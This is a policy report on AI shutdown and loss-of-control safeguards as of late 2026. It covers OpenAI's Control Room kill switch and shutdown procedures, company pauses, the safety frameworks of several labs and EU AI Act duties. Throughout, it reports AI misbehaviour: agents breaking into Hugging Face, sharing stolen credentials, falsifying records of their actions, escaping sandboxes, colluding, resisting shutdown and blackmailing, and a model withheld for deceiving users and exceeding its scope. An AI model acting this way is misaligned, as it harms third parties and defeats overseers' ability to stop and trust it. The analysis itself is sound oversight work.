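After the July incident, Casar led about 30 lawmakers in asking OpenAI for its internal logs and its plans for preventing a repeat. OpenAI replied in a letter to Casar and another House Democrat, Doris Matsui, that engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters, which reviewed the letter (The Indian Express, *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems*). Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a ‘kill switch’* dates the letter to 2 September, but the lawmakers later dated it to 31 August.

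The procedure in the letter matches a fuller description in OpenAI's technical report:

1. Automated monitors look for signs such as deception, theft of data or attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI's goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor picks up concerning activity.
2. The most severe alerts page security and research staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment.
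3. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The third step is the most important change because it makes stopping the default. On 27 June, the on-call staff let a suspicious run continue. Under the new rule, if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe, they would have had to show that it was false to let the run continue.

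Half an hour may still be too long once an attack is under way. On 11 July, agents were sharing Hugging Face's production credentials with each other only 29 minutes after uploading their first malicious file to the platform. But if OpenAI's replay is right, the first alert would have come more than a day earlier, and staff who followed the rule would have paused the runs in time.

In the September incident, a person was reviewing the alert within 18 minutes, but the run continued for another two and a half hours, well beyond the limit OpenAI had published in August. The rule requires staff to pause the activity, but they also need a working mechanism for doing so.

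OpenAI wanted more automation for this reason. In August it was working on a system that would end evaluations if the people it paged did not respond, and on tools to halt evaluations across the company by type of agent or task. Digital Trends reports that the eventual goal is for monitors to shut down sufficiently serious activity without waiting for a person. These were still plans at the time of the letter, and the September failure is a reason to seek proof that they work. Congress could also require such a capability through the AI Kill Switch Act.

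Rep. Greg Casar was not satisfied, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had released the logs he asked for. OpenAI had instead pointed to a conference presentation, a blog post, its technical reports and the investigation by METR and Redwood, according to a follow-up letter from his office. Without the logs, lawmakers cannot check for themselves how the agents behaved when OpenAI began to stop them.

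### The pauses that followed

Both companies also paused some of their work. Several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results.

| Company | What it paused | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
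| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and inference with tools for its most capable models | From late September; training resumed on 1 October |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, reported on 31 August |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next flagship model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

None of these stopped all development. During the August pause OpenAI strengthened and red-teamed its research environments. It then resumed some smaller training runs and evaluations while the largest run stayed on hold, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives 28 August as the end of that hold. Separately, on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to the research model behind the break-in and to that model's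 derivatives. It allows this work to restart only case by case, under added restrictions.

The September pause was broader but probably lasted less than two weeks. The House Democrats' letter of 29 October describes it as still in force and asks OpenAI to keep it until there is independent oversight, but OpenAI had announced on 23 October that training resumed on 1 October. For the three weeks before that announcement, anyone outside the company who relied on its public statements would have believed that training was still on hold.

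OpenAI has restarted training its frontier models, now without internet access, and gives agents a stored collection of web pages instead, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Before the restart, it had teams of agents try to break out of the new environment. They found previously unknown flaws, including ways to escape the virtual machines that isolated them, which OpenAI says it fixed. The company plans to keep the restriction until other safeguards improve enough to justify wider access, but has not specified what would be enough.

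In late September, OpenAI also withheld a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

Anthropic's first pause followed its own breaches, and it described the measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The second pause is harder to count as a response to the incidents. On 30 November chief executive Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining for its next flagship model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large dataset. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei attributed the delay to the need for stronger safeguards and wrote that no safety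 incident had caused it. Smaller research runs continue, but the delay is still in effect as of 4 December, and Amodei has said Anthropic will extend it if security has not improved enough by January.

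## What have the AI companies committed to?

For most company promises about models that evade control, the company writes the rule, runs the tests and judges the results. Anthropic, for example, will decide whether its own current pause lasts beyond January. The main promises are in the companies' safety frameworks, an idea the nonprofit METR proposed in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published a framework. Several of them had promised to do so at the Seoul AI summit in 2024.

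These frameworks began mainly as a response to misuse, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. They can do little about shutdown resistance or deception unless they require a company to act when a model shows such behaviour or the ability to carry it out. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have each handled this differently.

### Google DeepMind's stealth threshold

In September 2025, Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its framework, which accounted for the risk that a model might try to stop people from shutting it down or modifying it, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The current version, 3.1, of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April 2026, has a threshold that covers much of the same risk, though it does not mention shutdown by name.

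A model reaches this threshold, called "Stealth and Situational Awareness", when it can discover and use details of its own deployment, and can get round basic oversight, to the point where Google DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" without extra safeguards. Because the threshold tests ability, a model could be above it without ever having resisted shutdown, and clumsy resistance in an experiment like Palisade's might not be enough to reach it.

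Google DeepMind uses threat-specific tests, which it calls early warning evaluations, and expert judgement to determine whether a model has reached a threshold. The framework doesn't name a test or set a pass mark for stealth. The only fixed deadline for a full assessment is a new frontier model's first release outside the company, though Google DeepMind says it also assesses models at other times as appropriate.

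Once a model crosses the threshold, Google DeepMind must periodically assess the risk that remains after its safeguards, including the risk from sensitive uses inside Google. If it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it must add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. Alternatively, it can accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. This is hard to judge well because a small change in a prompt can greatly change how often a model resists shutdown.

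Stealth is also only a "tracked" level, a category that Google DeepMind added in version 3.1 for harm that is significant but not severe. Unlike stealth, the more serious "critical" levels require a safety case, a structured argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Google DeepMind also aims to inform governments when a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated risk to public safety, but it states no such aim for stealth.

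The critical levels in the same part of the framework concern AI research. A model reaches the higher level if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Google DeepMind recommends much stronger protection of such a model's weights, partly because the same measures guard against the model copying itself out. It adds that the whole industry would have to adopt this degree of protection.

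The stealth rules apply before an external release and before "high-risk" internal deployment, such as when Google uses a model to build its own security infrastructure. They do not apply to further development. OpenAI's agents were taking a capability test when they broke into Hugging Face, and it isn't clear that a similar test at Google would count as a deployment. If it doesn't, the framework would require nothing before such a test.

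Google DeepMind can also accept weaker security for a model at the stealth level if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights are greater than the risks. This is an odd exception for a threshold about human control, because a company can't take back weights it has published.

The decision belongs to "the appropriate governance function", which the framework does not identify. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a comparison of company plans, quotes an earlier Google DeepMind text that named three internal councils as examples of who would approve a response. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, describes the new version as an improvement overall, particularly the tracked levels, but calls its governance section thin and finds little outside accountability. That seems fair, since the section is a single paragraph and an outsider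 could not use it to work out who had approved a risky model.

### OpenAI's missing threshold

OpenAI has no equivalent threshold. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets "High" and "Critical" levels for its tracked categories, which are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. The framework requires safeguards before release for a model at the High level, and during development as well for one at the Critical level.

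OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* puts behaviour closer to shutdown resistance in a separate list of research categories, which covers undermining safeguards, sandbagging, autonomous replication and adaptation, long-range autonomy, and nuclear and radiological risks. OpenAI thought these could lead to severe harm but did not yet meet its criteria for tracking, so it promised to study them. A model could therefore sabotage its own shutdown in every test without reaching any of the framework's thresholds.

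The framework covers such a model indirectly if it is also good at hacking. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published when version 2 came out, points out that cyber is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model for cyber on 1 September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model, given suitable tools and access, can find new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. Cyber capability is a sensible trigger because a model skilled at hacking is harder to contain, but it would miss a model that deceives its overseers without being good at hacking.

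OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership, which makes the decision, and to a safety committee of the board. OpenAI is therefore clearer than Google DeepMind about who decides, although everyone involved is part of OpenAI.

OpenAI no longer thinks its Preparedness Framework is enough. On 18 August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and early signs of Astra's abilities, it announced a rewrite. It wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework, and that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Much of the current framework dates back to 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, which also reports that OpenAI described the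 changes as part of a wider tightening of standards and not solely a response to the break-in.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. A company that accepts this overhead has made a more substantial change than one that only edits a policy. But OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by 4 December, more than three months after the announcement, so outsiders can still hold the company only to the 2025 version.

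Loss of control is a risk area in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, but only a research topic in its Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework, written for regulators, explains how OpenAI's practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. In some cases it also covers models used only inside the company that could circumvent oversight. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for OpenAI's own approach, and OpenAI notes that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

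### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Anthropic once made the strongest promise of the three. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

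Under version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The policy separates recommendations for the whole industry from what Anthropic will do alone, and puts its commitments related to competitors in an appendix. The argument for the change is that a careful company that stops by itself may let less careful ones take the lead. The argument against it is that a company is most tempted to skip a safeguard when a rival is close behind, which is when the new policy lets it continue.

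People still dispute how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the new version, denied that the old pledge had always depended on other companies making similar ones. He argued that the old policy read as unconditional, and that Anthropic could have written the condition down if it had meant one. GovAI's description of the first version supports him, since it mentions no such condition.

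The current text is version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026. Anthropic now relies mainly on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for its safety work, and on Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models and which outsiders may review. The February version addresses deception through a threshold for sabotage. The threshold covers models that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets and some capacity for subterfuge, so they could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences later. Like Google DeepMind's stealth level, it depends on what a model could do, so a high rate of shutdown resistance in a test would be only one piece of evidence.

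When a model reaches such a threshold, Anthropic has to argue in writing that the risk is acceptable or explain what it will do about it. This continues a requirement from Anthropic's 2025 policy, which called for an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

Anthropic's management makes the decisions, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in Anthropic and choose part of its board, can have some of the evidence checked. Since version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, the trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's change log. The approval matters because a company that chooses its own reviewers can choose lenient ones. These powers do not include a direct veto over a release.

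Anthropic paused some work in August and postponed a major training run in November, after dropping its own requirement to do so. OpenAI's pauses were also mostly voluntary. These decisions are some evidence that a company can hold back without a binding rule, at least when its own models' behavior has just embarrassed it. They are weaker evidence of how it would act if a rival were a month ahead.

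### Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other large American developers have published frameworks too. The table gives their 2025 texts, which later versions may have changed.

| Framework | Trigger for resistance or deception | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, February 2025 | None; the thresholds cover cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons | Meta stops development if it cannot reduce a critical risk in those areas |
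| Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, February 2025 | None specifically; Microsoft tracks "advanced autonomy", the ability to complete expert-level tasks alone | Microsoft pauses development and deployment if it cannot reduce a risk enough |
| xAI's *Risk Management Framework*, August 2025 | A dishonesty rate of 50% or more on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure | xAI does not deploy the model; it may also temporarily shut down a system that makes a catastrophe materially more likely |

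xAI is the only one of the six companies here with a published number for dishonesty. The number is very generous, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. It also measures the wrong thing for shutdown. In Palisade's tests, xAI's Grok 4 often resisted shutdown even after clear instructions, and a test of lying would not have picked that up.

### Rules addressed to the model

Companies also publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI updated its rules, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that a new section requires the model to actively support attempts to oversee it, correct it or shut it down. The model should keep its actions legible and flag any evidence that it is misaligned or that somebody has compromised its oversight. It may disagree with a decision, but it must say so instead of acting on the disagreement.

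Some of the other changes look like lessons from the summer, although OpenAI may have had other reasons too. The model must not get around a prohibition by delegating the work or acting indirectly. It must also treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation, training run or evaluation, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise. That rule is relevant to the tests in which Gemini's reasoning raised the possibility that a shutdown message was part of a puzzle. Zvi finds it strange that the rule mentions only side effects, since direct effects could be just as real.

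But OpenAI also loosened one rule in the Model Spec, the general duty to control side effects and tell the user about them. The duty used to be at the "root" level, which nobody outside OpenAI can override. It is now a user-level principle, so a user can explicitly set it aside. Zvi reports that this may make little practical difference, because users could already permit a lot.

Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for Claude. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, including attempts to pause or stop Claude, even when it thinks the decision is wrong. Claude can object openly or decline to take part, but it should not lie, sabotage the work or try to escape. According to Zvi, OpenAI mostly writes principles and rules of action, while Anthropic tries to shape a character that would want to behave this way. It isn't obvious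 which works better for shutdown, because a rule is easier to test but a character might carry over better to situations no rule covers.

Both documents are applied through training, which makes the behaviour they describe more likely but does not guarantee it. After Kutasov and colleagues' character training, the model still resorted to blackmail in 19% of runs, a failure rate that would make an off switch useless. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec and that it is still exploring ways to train the principles in, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

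The model also has to judge who is giving the order. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026), an agent shut itself down for a stranger using its owner's display name. The agent was in a sense too obedient. Requiring a model to accept every shutdown order would make it easy to sabotage, but if the rule covers only legitimate orders, the model has to decide which orders are legitimate.

A switch outside the model avoids both difficulties because it doesn't need the model's cooperation. OpenAI introduced one on 9 November 2026, according to the date in OpenAI's *Safety* listings. It is called Control Room, and Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

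1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment or an evaluation, and the job's code requests an identification number from Control Room.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends that number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a monitoring system or a researcher has told Control Room to stop the job, the engine refuses the request.

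After that, the job's own code can keep running, but it gets no more output from the model, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains. OpenAI put the control at this point because research code is scattered and changes constantly, whereas all requests go through a few inference systems. An agent could therefore interfere with the program around it and still lose access to the model. It would have to attack Control Room or the inference engine to stay running.

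OpenAI says the stop takes effect within 35 seconds of the instruction. The delay exists because the engines briefly store recent permissions instead of checking every request afresh, and OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. If Control Room itself fails, the engines refuse all requests. In November this safeguard covered research on frontier models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report. The Insider adds that OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system, which is important because OpenAI overlooked a running copy in July.

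Control Room would have helped in the September incident, when the automatic stop failed, but not on 27 June, when staff let the run continue, because the 35 seconds start only once a person or an automated system decides to stop a run. CIOL points out that OpenAI has not published independent test results, the number of jobs it has stopped with Control Room or the number of false alarms. The system covers only research. OpenAI says its service for customers is more centralised and already has ways to take a model down.

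The switch is far more dependable than the conduct rule for stopping a system, but the two fail in different circumstances, so it makes sense to have both. Control Room cannot stop a stolen copy on someone else's machines, but the copy would still have whatever habits its training gave it. However, Google DeepMind notes in its framework that anyone who holds the weights may be able to remove safeguards the developer trained in. A conduct rule might also prevent harm in the minutes before anyone notices a problem.

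### How the commitments fared in autumn 2026

In late September, less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the clearest case of a company acting on its own test results. Zvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal the new model had regressed in two respects. She said it was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe.

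Nothing in the published Preparedness Framework seems to have required this decision, because the framework's tracked categories include neither deception nor a model exceeding its scope. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a normal product decision, saying the model would not have been good for users. That is partly right, since customers don't want an assistant that lies about its work, but it makes the case weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a deceptive model that customers liked. OpenAI still hoped to train later GPT-6 models from the same base.

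Still, the decision was costly, and OpenAI made it publicly. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, presents the decision as part of a review that continues from research through internal use to release. OpenAI relies mostly on containment during research, on alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and on protection against both misuse and misalignment at release. The next decision of this kind would be easier to predict and check if the rewritten framework made the alignment tests a threshold.

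OpenAI made a broader proposal on 28 September. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case of the kind that aviation and nuclear power use. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

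The guidelines are more concrete than the aspiration. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several:

- Don't reward a model for cheating on a task, and penalise attempts to hack the test environment.
- Track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set limits that block further training.
- Keep automated graders from seeing a model's written reasoning, so that the model does not learn to hide it from monitors.
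- Let partly trained models attack the sandbox, under supervision, to find its weaknesses.
- Store records of agents' actions so that nobody can alter them.
- Give monitors an alarm that alerts a person and automatically pauses the run.

Most of these address something that went wrong at OpenAI. In July, for instance, some agents falsified evidence of what they had done, and tamper-proof records would make that much harder. But the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or public use of the finished model.

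On 1 October, three days after publishing the guidelines, OpenAI resumed the training it had paused, while still working on a framework to codify them. By November it had put part of the proposal into practice. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety case before it can run in Control Room. How much this achieves depends on whether OpenAI requires a rigorous argument or approves a short form, because the system checks only that the safety case has been approved.

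In September 2026 Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and committed Anthropic to the arrangement. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. This would go well beyond the short investigation that METR and Redwood Research carried out in the summer. Embedded evaluators could ask about events outside the period that OpenAI chose for that investigation, including how the agents behaved when OpenAI finally stopped them.

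However, the pledge leaves important details to the companies. An evaluator who can't read the logs, or can't publish without the company's consent, would add little to the work of an internal safety team. An evaluator who depends on the company for future access might hesitate to criticise it. The pledge would be easier to trust if the companies published the evaluators' terms of access, including whom the evaluators may tell about a problem.

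Companies are also looking for rules that would bind their rivals. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as Zvi reports. OpenAI has since proposed shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show adequate safeguards before continuing, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary from 1 December. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal does not settle where the threshold lies or how a developer would pass. Until the companies agree on a threshold, none of them has to stop. The proposal addresses the same problem that led Anthropic to drop its pledge, which is that a company that stops alone falls behind.

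### What outsiders make of the commitments

Scored ratings of the companies exist, but they are older than most of these documents. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has a panel of outside experts grade companies on public evidence and answers to a questionnaire. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. No company scored above a D on existential safety, the part that covers plans for controlling very capable systems. Google DeepMind objected that the previous edition did not take all of its safety work into account. The company may be right, but outside experts have difficulty giving credit for work they cannot see.

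These grades measure how good a company's practices look overall, not whether it kept to its own framework, which is harder to establish when the thresholds are vague. The critique of OpenAI's 2025 framework praises its attention to misaligned models inside the company, but finds that OpenAI generally does not state how sure it must be that a safeguard works, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Google DeepMind's "acceptable level" of risk is similarly vague. An auditor could confirm that somebody at Google made the judgement, but could hardly show that the judgement broke the framework.

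Anthropic's outside reviews come closest to a regular check, since a reviewer can at least compare a Risk Report with the evidence behind it. But Anthropic wrote the standard the report has to meet, and it has revised the policy four times since February.

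## What does European Union law require?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets a public authority check some of what companies would otherwise judge for themselves. It has separate rules for high-risk systems, which are used in sensitive settings such as hiring or medical devices, and for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are the most capable models and could cause large-scale harm if they failed. Only the rules for high-risk systems require a stop button, and they don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The rules for the most capable models already apply, but they cover shutdown only as part of assessing and reducing risk.

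### The stop button for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act classifies a system as high-risk based on its use, regardless of how capable its model is. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, credit scoring, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement among the areas covered. The high-risk rules also cover AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. They would apply to an agent that sorts job applications but usually not to a coding agent, even if both run on the same model.

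Article 14 of the Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interrupt it "through a ‘stop’ button or a similar procedure" (European Commission, *Article 14*, consolidated text). The procedure must halt the system in a safe state. For a lift, that might mean stopping at the nearest floor. A safe state is much less clear for an agent halfway through a batch of bank payments, because stopping it could leave some people paid twice and others not at all.

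The provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company that puts it on the market, must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. An employer that buys a hiring agent might therefore get a stop button in the software and instructions for revoking the agent's access to its email. Under Article 26, the employer, as the deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

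Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can oversee the system effectively, though it does not mention systems that resist being stopped. A provider could hardly claim effective oversight of an agent that can disable its own stop button. But overseers must be able to stop the system only "as appropriate and proportionate", which gives providers room to argue about how robust the button must be. European technical standards are supposed to settle such details, but they are late.

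The duty doesn't apply yet, partly because the standards are late. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most high-risk duties were due to start. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as recruitment, a delay of 16 months, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, a delay of a year. Legal 500 reports that lawmakers also cited delays in setting up national authorities. The new dates are fixed, so companies can't count on another extension if the standards are still unfinished.

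The delay will still matter after 2027, because a system already on the market when the duty starts falls under it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An employer could use a hiring agent put on the market in November 2027 for years without a stop button that meets Article 14. Replacing the underlying model might count as a significant change, but providers have a reason to argue that it doesn't. Systems meant for public authorities do not get this open-ended exemption.

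### Duties for the most capable models

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). The chairs who drafted the safety rules for such models assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them, according to a statement published by the Future of Life Institute.

Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report, sets out what these companies must do:

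- Evaluate the model, including by red-teaming it.
- Assess and reduce systemic risks.
- Document serious incidents and report them to the authorities.
- Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

Developers who publish a model's weights are not exempt from these duties, which have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

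None of the four duties mentions shutdown, so the Act doesn't tell a company to build a reliable way to stop its model. A company might still decide that it needs one to reduce the risk, and a regulator might agree. The Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signing the Code is voluntary and gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Companies that don't sign must show this by other means.

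### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as the risk that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that this is one of four risks signatories must always assess. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

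The definition treats shutting down a model the same way as correcting it. It applies regardless of why control fails, so the dispute over what causes shutdown resistance doesn't affect it.

Signatories must consider what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what its surroundings allow. The table lists the items most relevant to shutdown.

| What the company considers | Examples |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Evading human oversight, copying itself, working out that it is being tested |
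| Propensities | Acting against human intent, harmfully resisting changes to its goals, seeking power, colluding with other AI systems |
| Surroundings | Access to tools, the amount of human oversight |

The Code is broader than Google DeepMind's stealth threshold, which depends only on a model's ability. Under the Code, a developer whose model often hinders shutdown in tests has to explain that behaviour, even if the model's attempts are clumsy. The item on collusion also looks well chosen, since hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack through a message board in July 2026.

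A signatory must set criteria for acceptable risk in advance. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if the risks meet them. If they don't, or soon won't, the company must take appropriate measures before going ahead:

1. It holds the model back from the market, restricts it, withdraws it or recalls it, as necessary.
2. It adds safeguards.
3. It assesses the risks again, and repeats the process until they are acceptable.

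As written, the Code is stricter than some of the companies' own frameworks. For example, it covers further development, which Google DeepMind's stealth rules do not.

Each company writes its own criteria, so a lenient company can accept more risk than a careful one. But signatories must give their safety framework and a report on each model's risks to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, so officials can compare what different companies accept even if the public can't.

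According to Arab48, the Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Amazon also signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, the part that deals with loss of control. Meta declined to sign in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Act still binds Meta, so the company has to show in another way that it manages the risk. This has become more pressing since Meta's agents hacked another organisation.

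### Can the Commission have a model withdrawn?

The Act comes close to letting the Commission order a company to take a dangerous model out of use, a power that would make the missing stop button matter less. Under *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it where "necessary and appropriate". Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that does not comply, so the request is in practice an order.

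The Commission can request extra safeguards against a systemic risk only after it has evaluated the model and found serious and substantiated concern. The text sets no such condition for requesting a withdrawal, so read literally, it allows the Commission to request this stronger measure without testing the model first. A company would probably challenge a request made on weak evidence.

For a model on sale in Europe, then, the two sets of rules differ less than they first appear to. A company that received such a request could close the service to European customers, which is one of the larger steps in shutting a model down.

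Restriction, withdrawal and recall apply to products on a market, so they would not have ended the internal test behind the Hugging Face attack. They also can't bring back model weights that have already been published.

Using this power is also slow compared with how fast an agent can act. The Commission has to learn of the problem, decide that a measure is justified and send the request, and it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first. It is unlikely to match the 35 seconds of OpenAI's Control Room, so it matters whether the company already has a working control. Article 14 requires such a control for a high-risk hiring tool, but the rules for the largest models let the Commission request a withdrawal without requiring the company to prove in advance that it can carry one out.

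One possible remedy is the structured dialogue, in which a company can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk and the Commission can make them legally binding. OpenAI could, for example, offer to keep Control Room running and let outsiders test it. If the Commission made that offer binding, a voluntary control would become enforceable without any change to the Act. No company appears to have made such an offer so far.

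The two sets of rules can apply to the same product. If a developer builds a high-risk system on its own model, the AI Office oversees both, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. From December 2027, a hiring agent that OpenAI built and sold would need a button that stops the agent, but the button would not have to stop every copy of the model inside it. The model would remain subject to risk assessment.

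### Do the rules apply to models in testing?

Whether any of these powers cover the 2026 incidents depends partly on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. The exemption does not apply to testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers quoted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) say it covers the labs' tests. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the Act, have also warned that current rules do not cover the testing phase.

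The Commission disagrees. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a provider suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*).

The Commission's reading makes practical sense, because a test that breaks into another company's servers is no longer confined to a laboratory. But it fits less easily with the exemption's wording, at least for a prototype that the company never meant to sell. The Commission has a stronger case when the model is already on sale, since the exemption covers only activity before a model reaches the market. Signatories to the Code have promised to manage risks during development, which helps somewhat. But the Code is voluntary, so that promise may not be enough to support a fine if the Act itself does not apply. No court appears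 to have ruled on the question.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its main powers can be roughly ranked by severity, but it does not have to use them in that order.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Use by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers | Used from August |
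| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | Test it, if necessary with outside experts and access to source code | No formal evaluation announced |
| Request measures (Article 93) | Have a provider add safeguards or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | None announced |

For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, a 3% fine would be €600 million. Fines also apply to companies that refuse the Commission access to a model or give it misleading information. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the detailed procedure for evaluations and fines came into force on 10 August.

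The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August. In one set of requests, the office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. In another, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data, so the often repeated figure of 30 requests overstates how many concerned loss of control.

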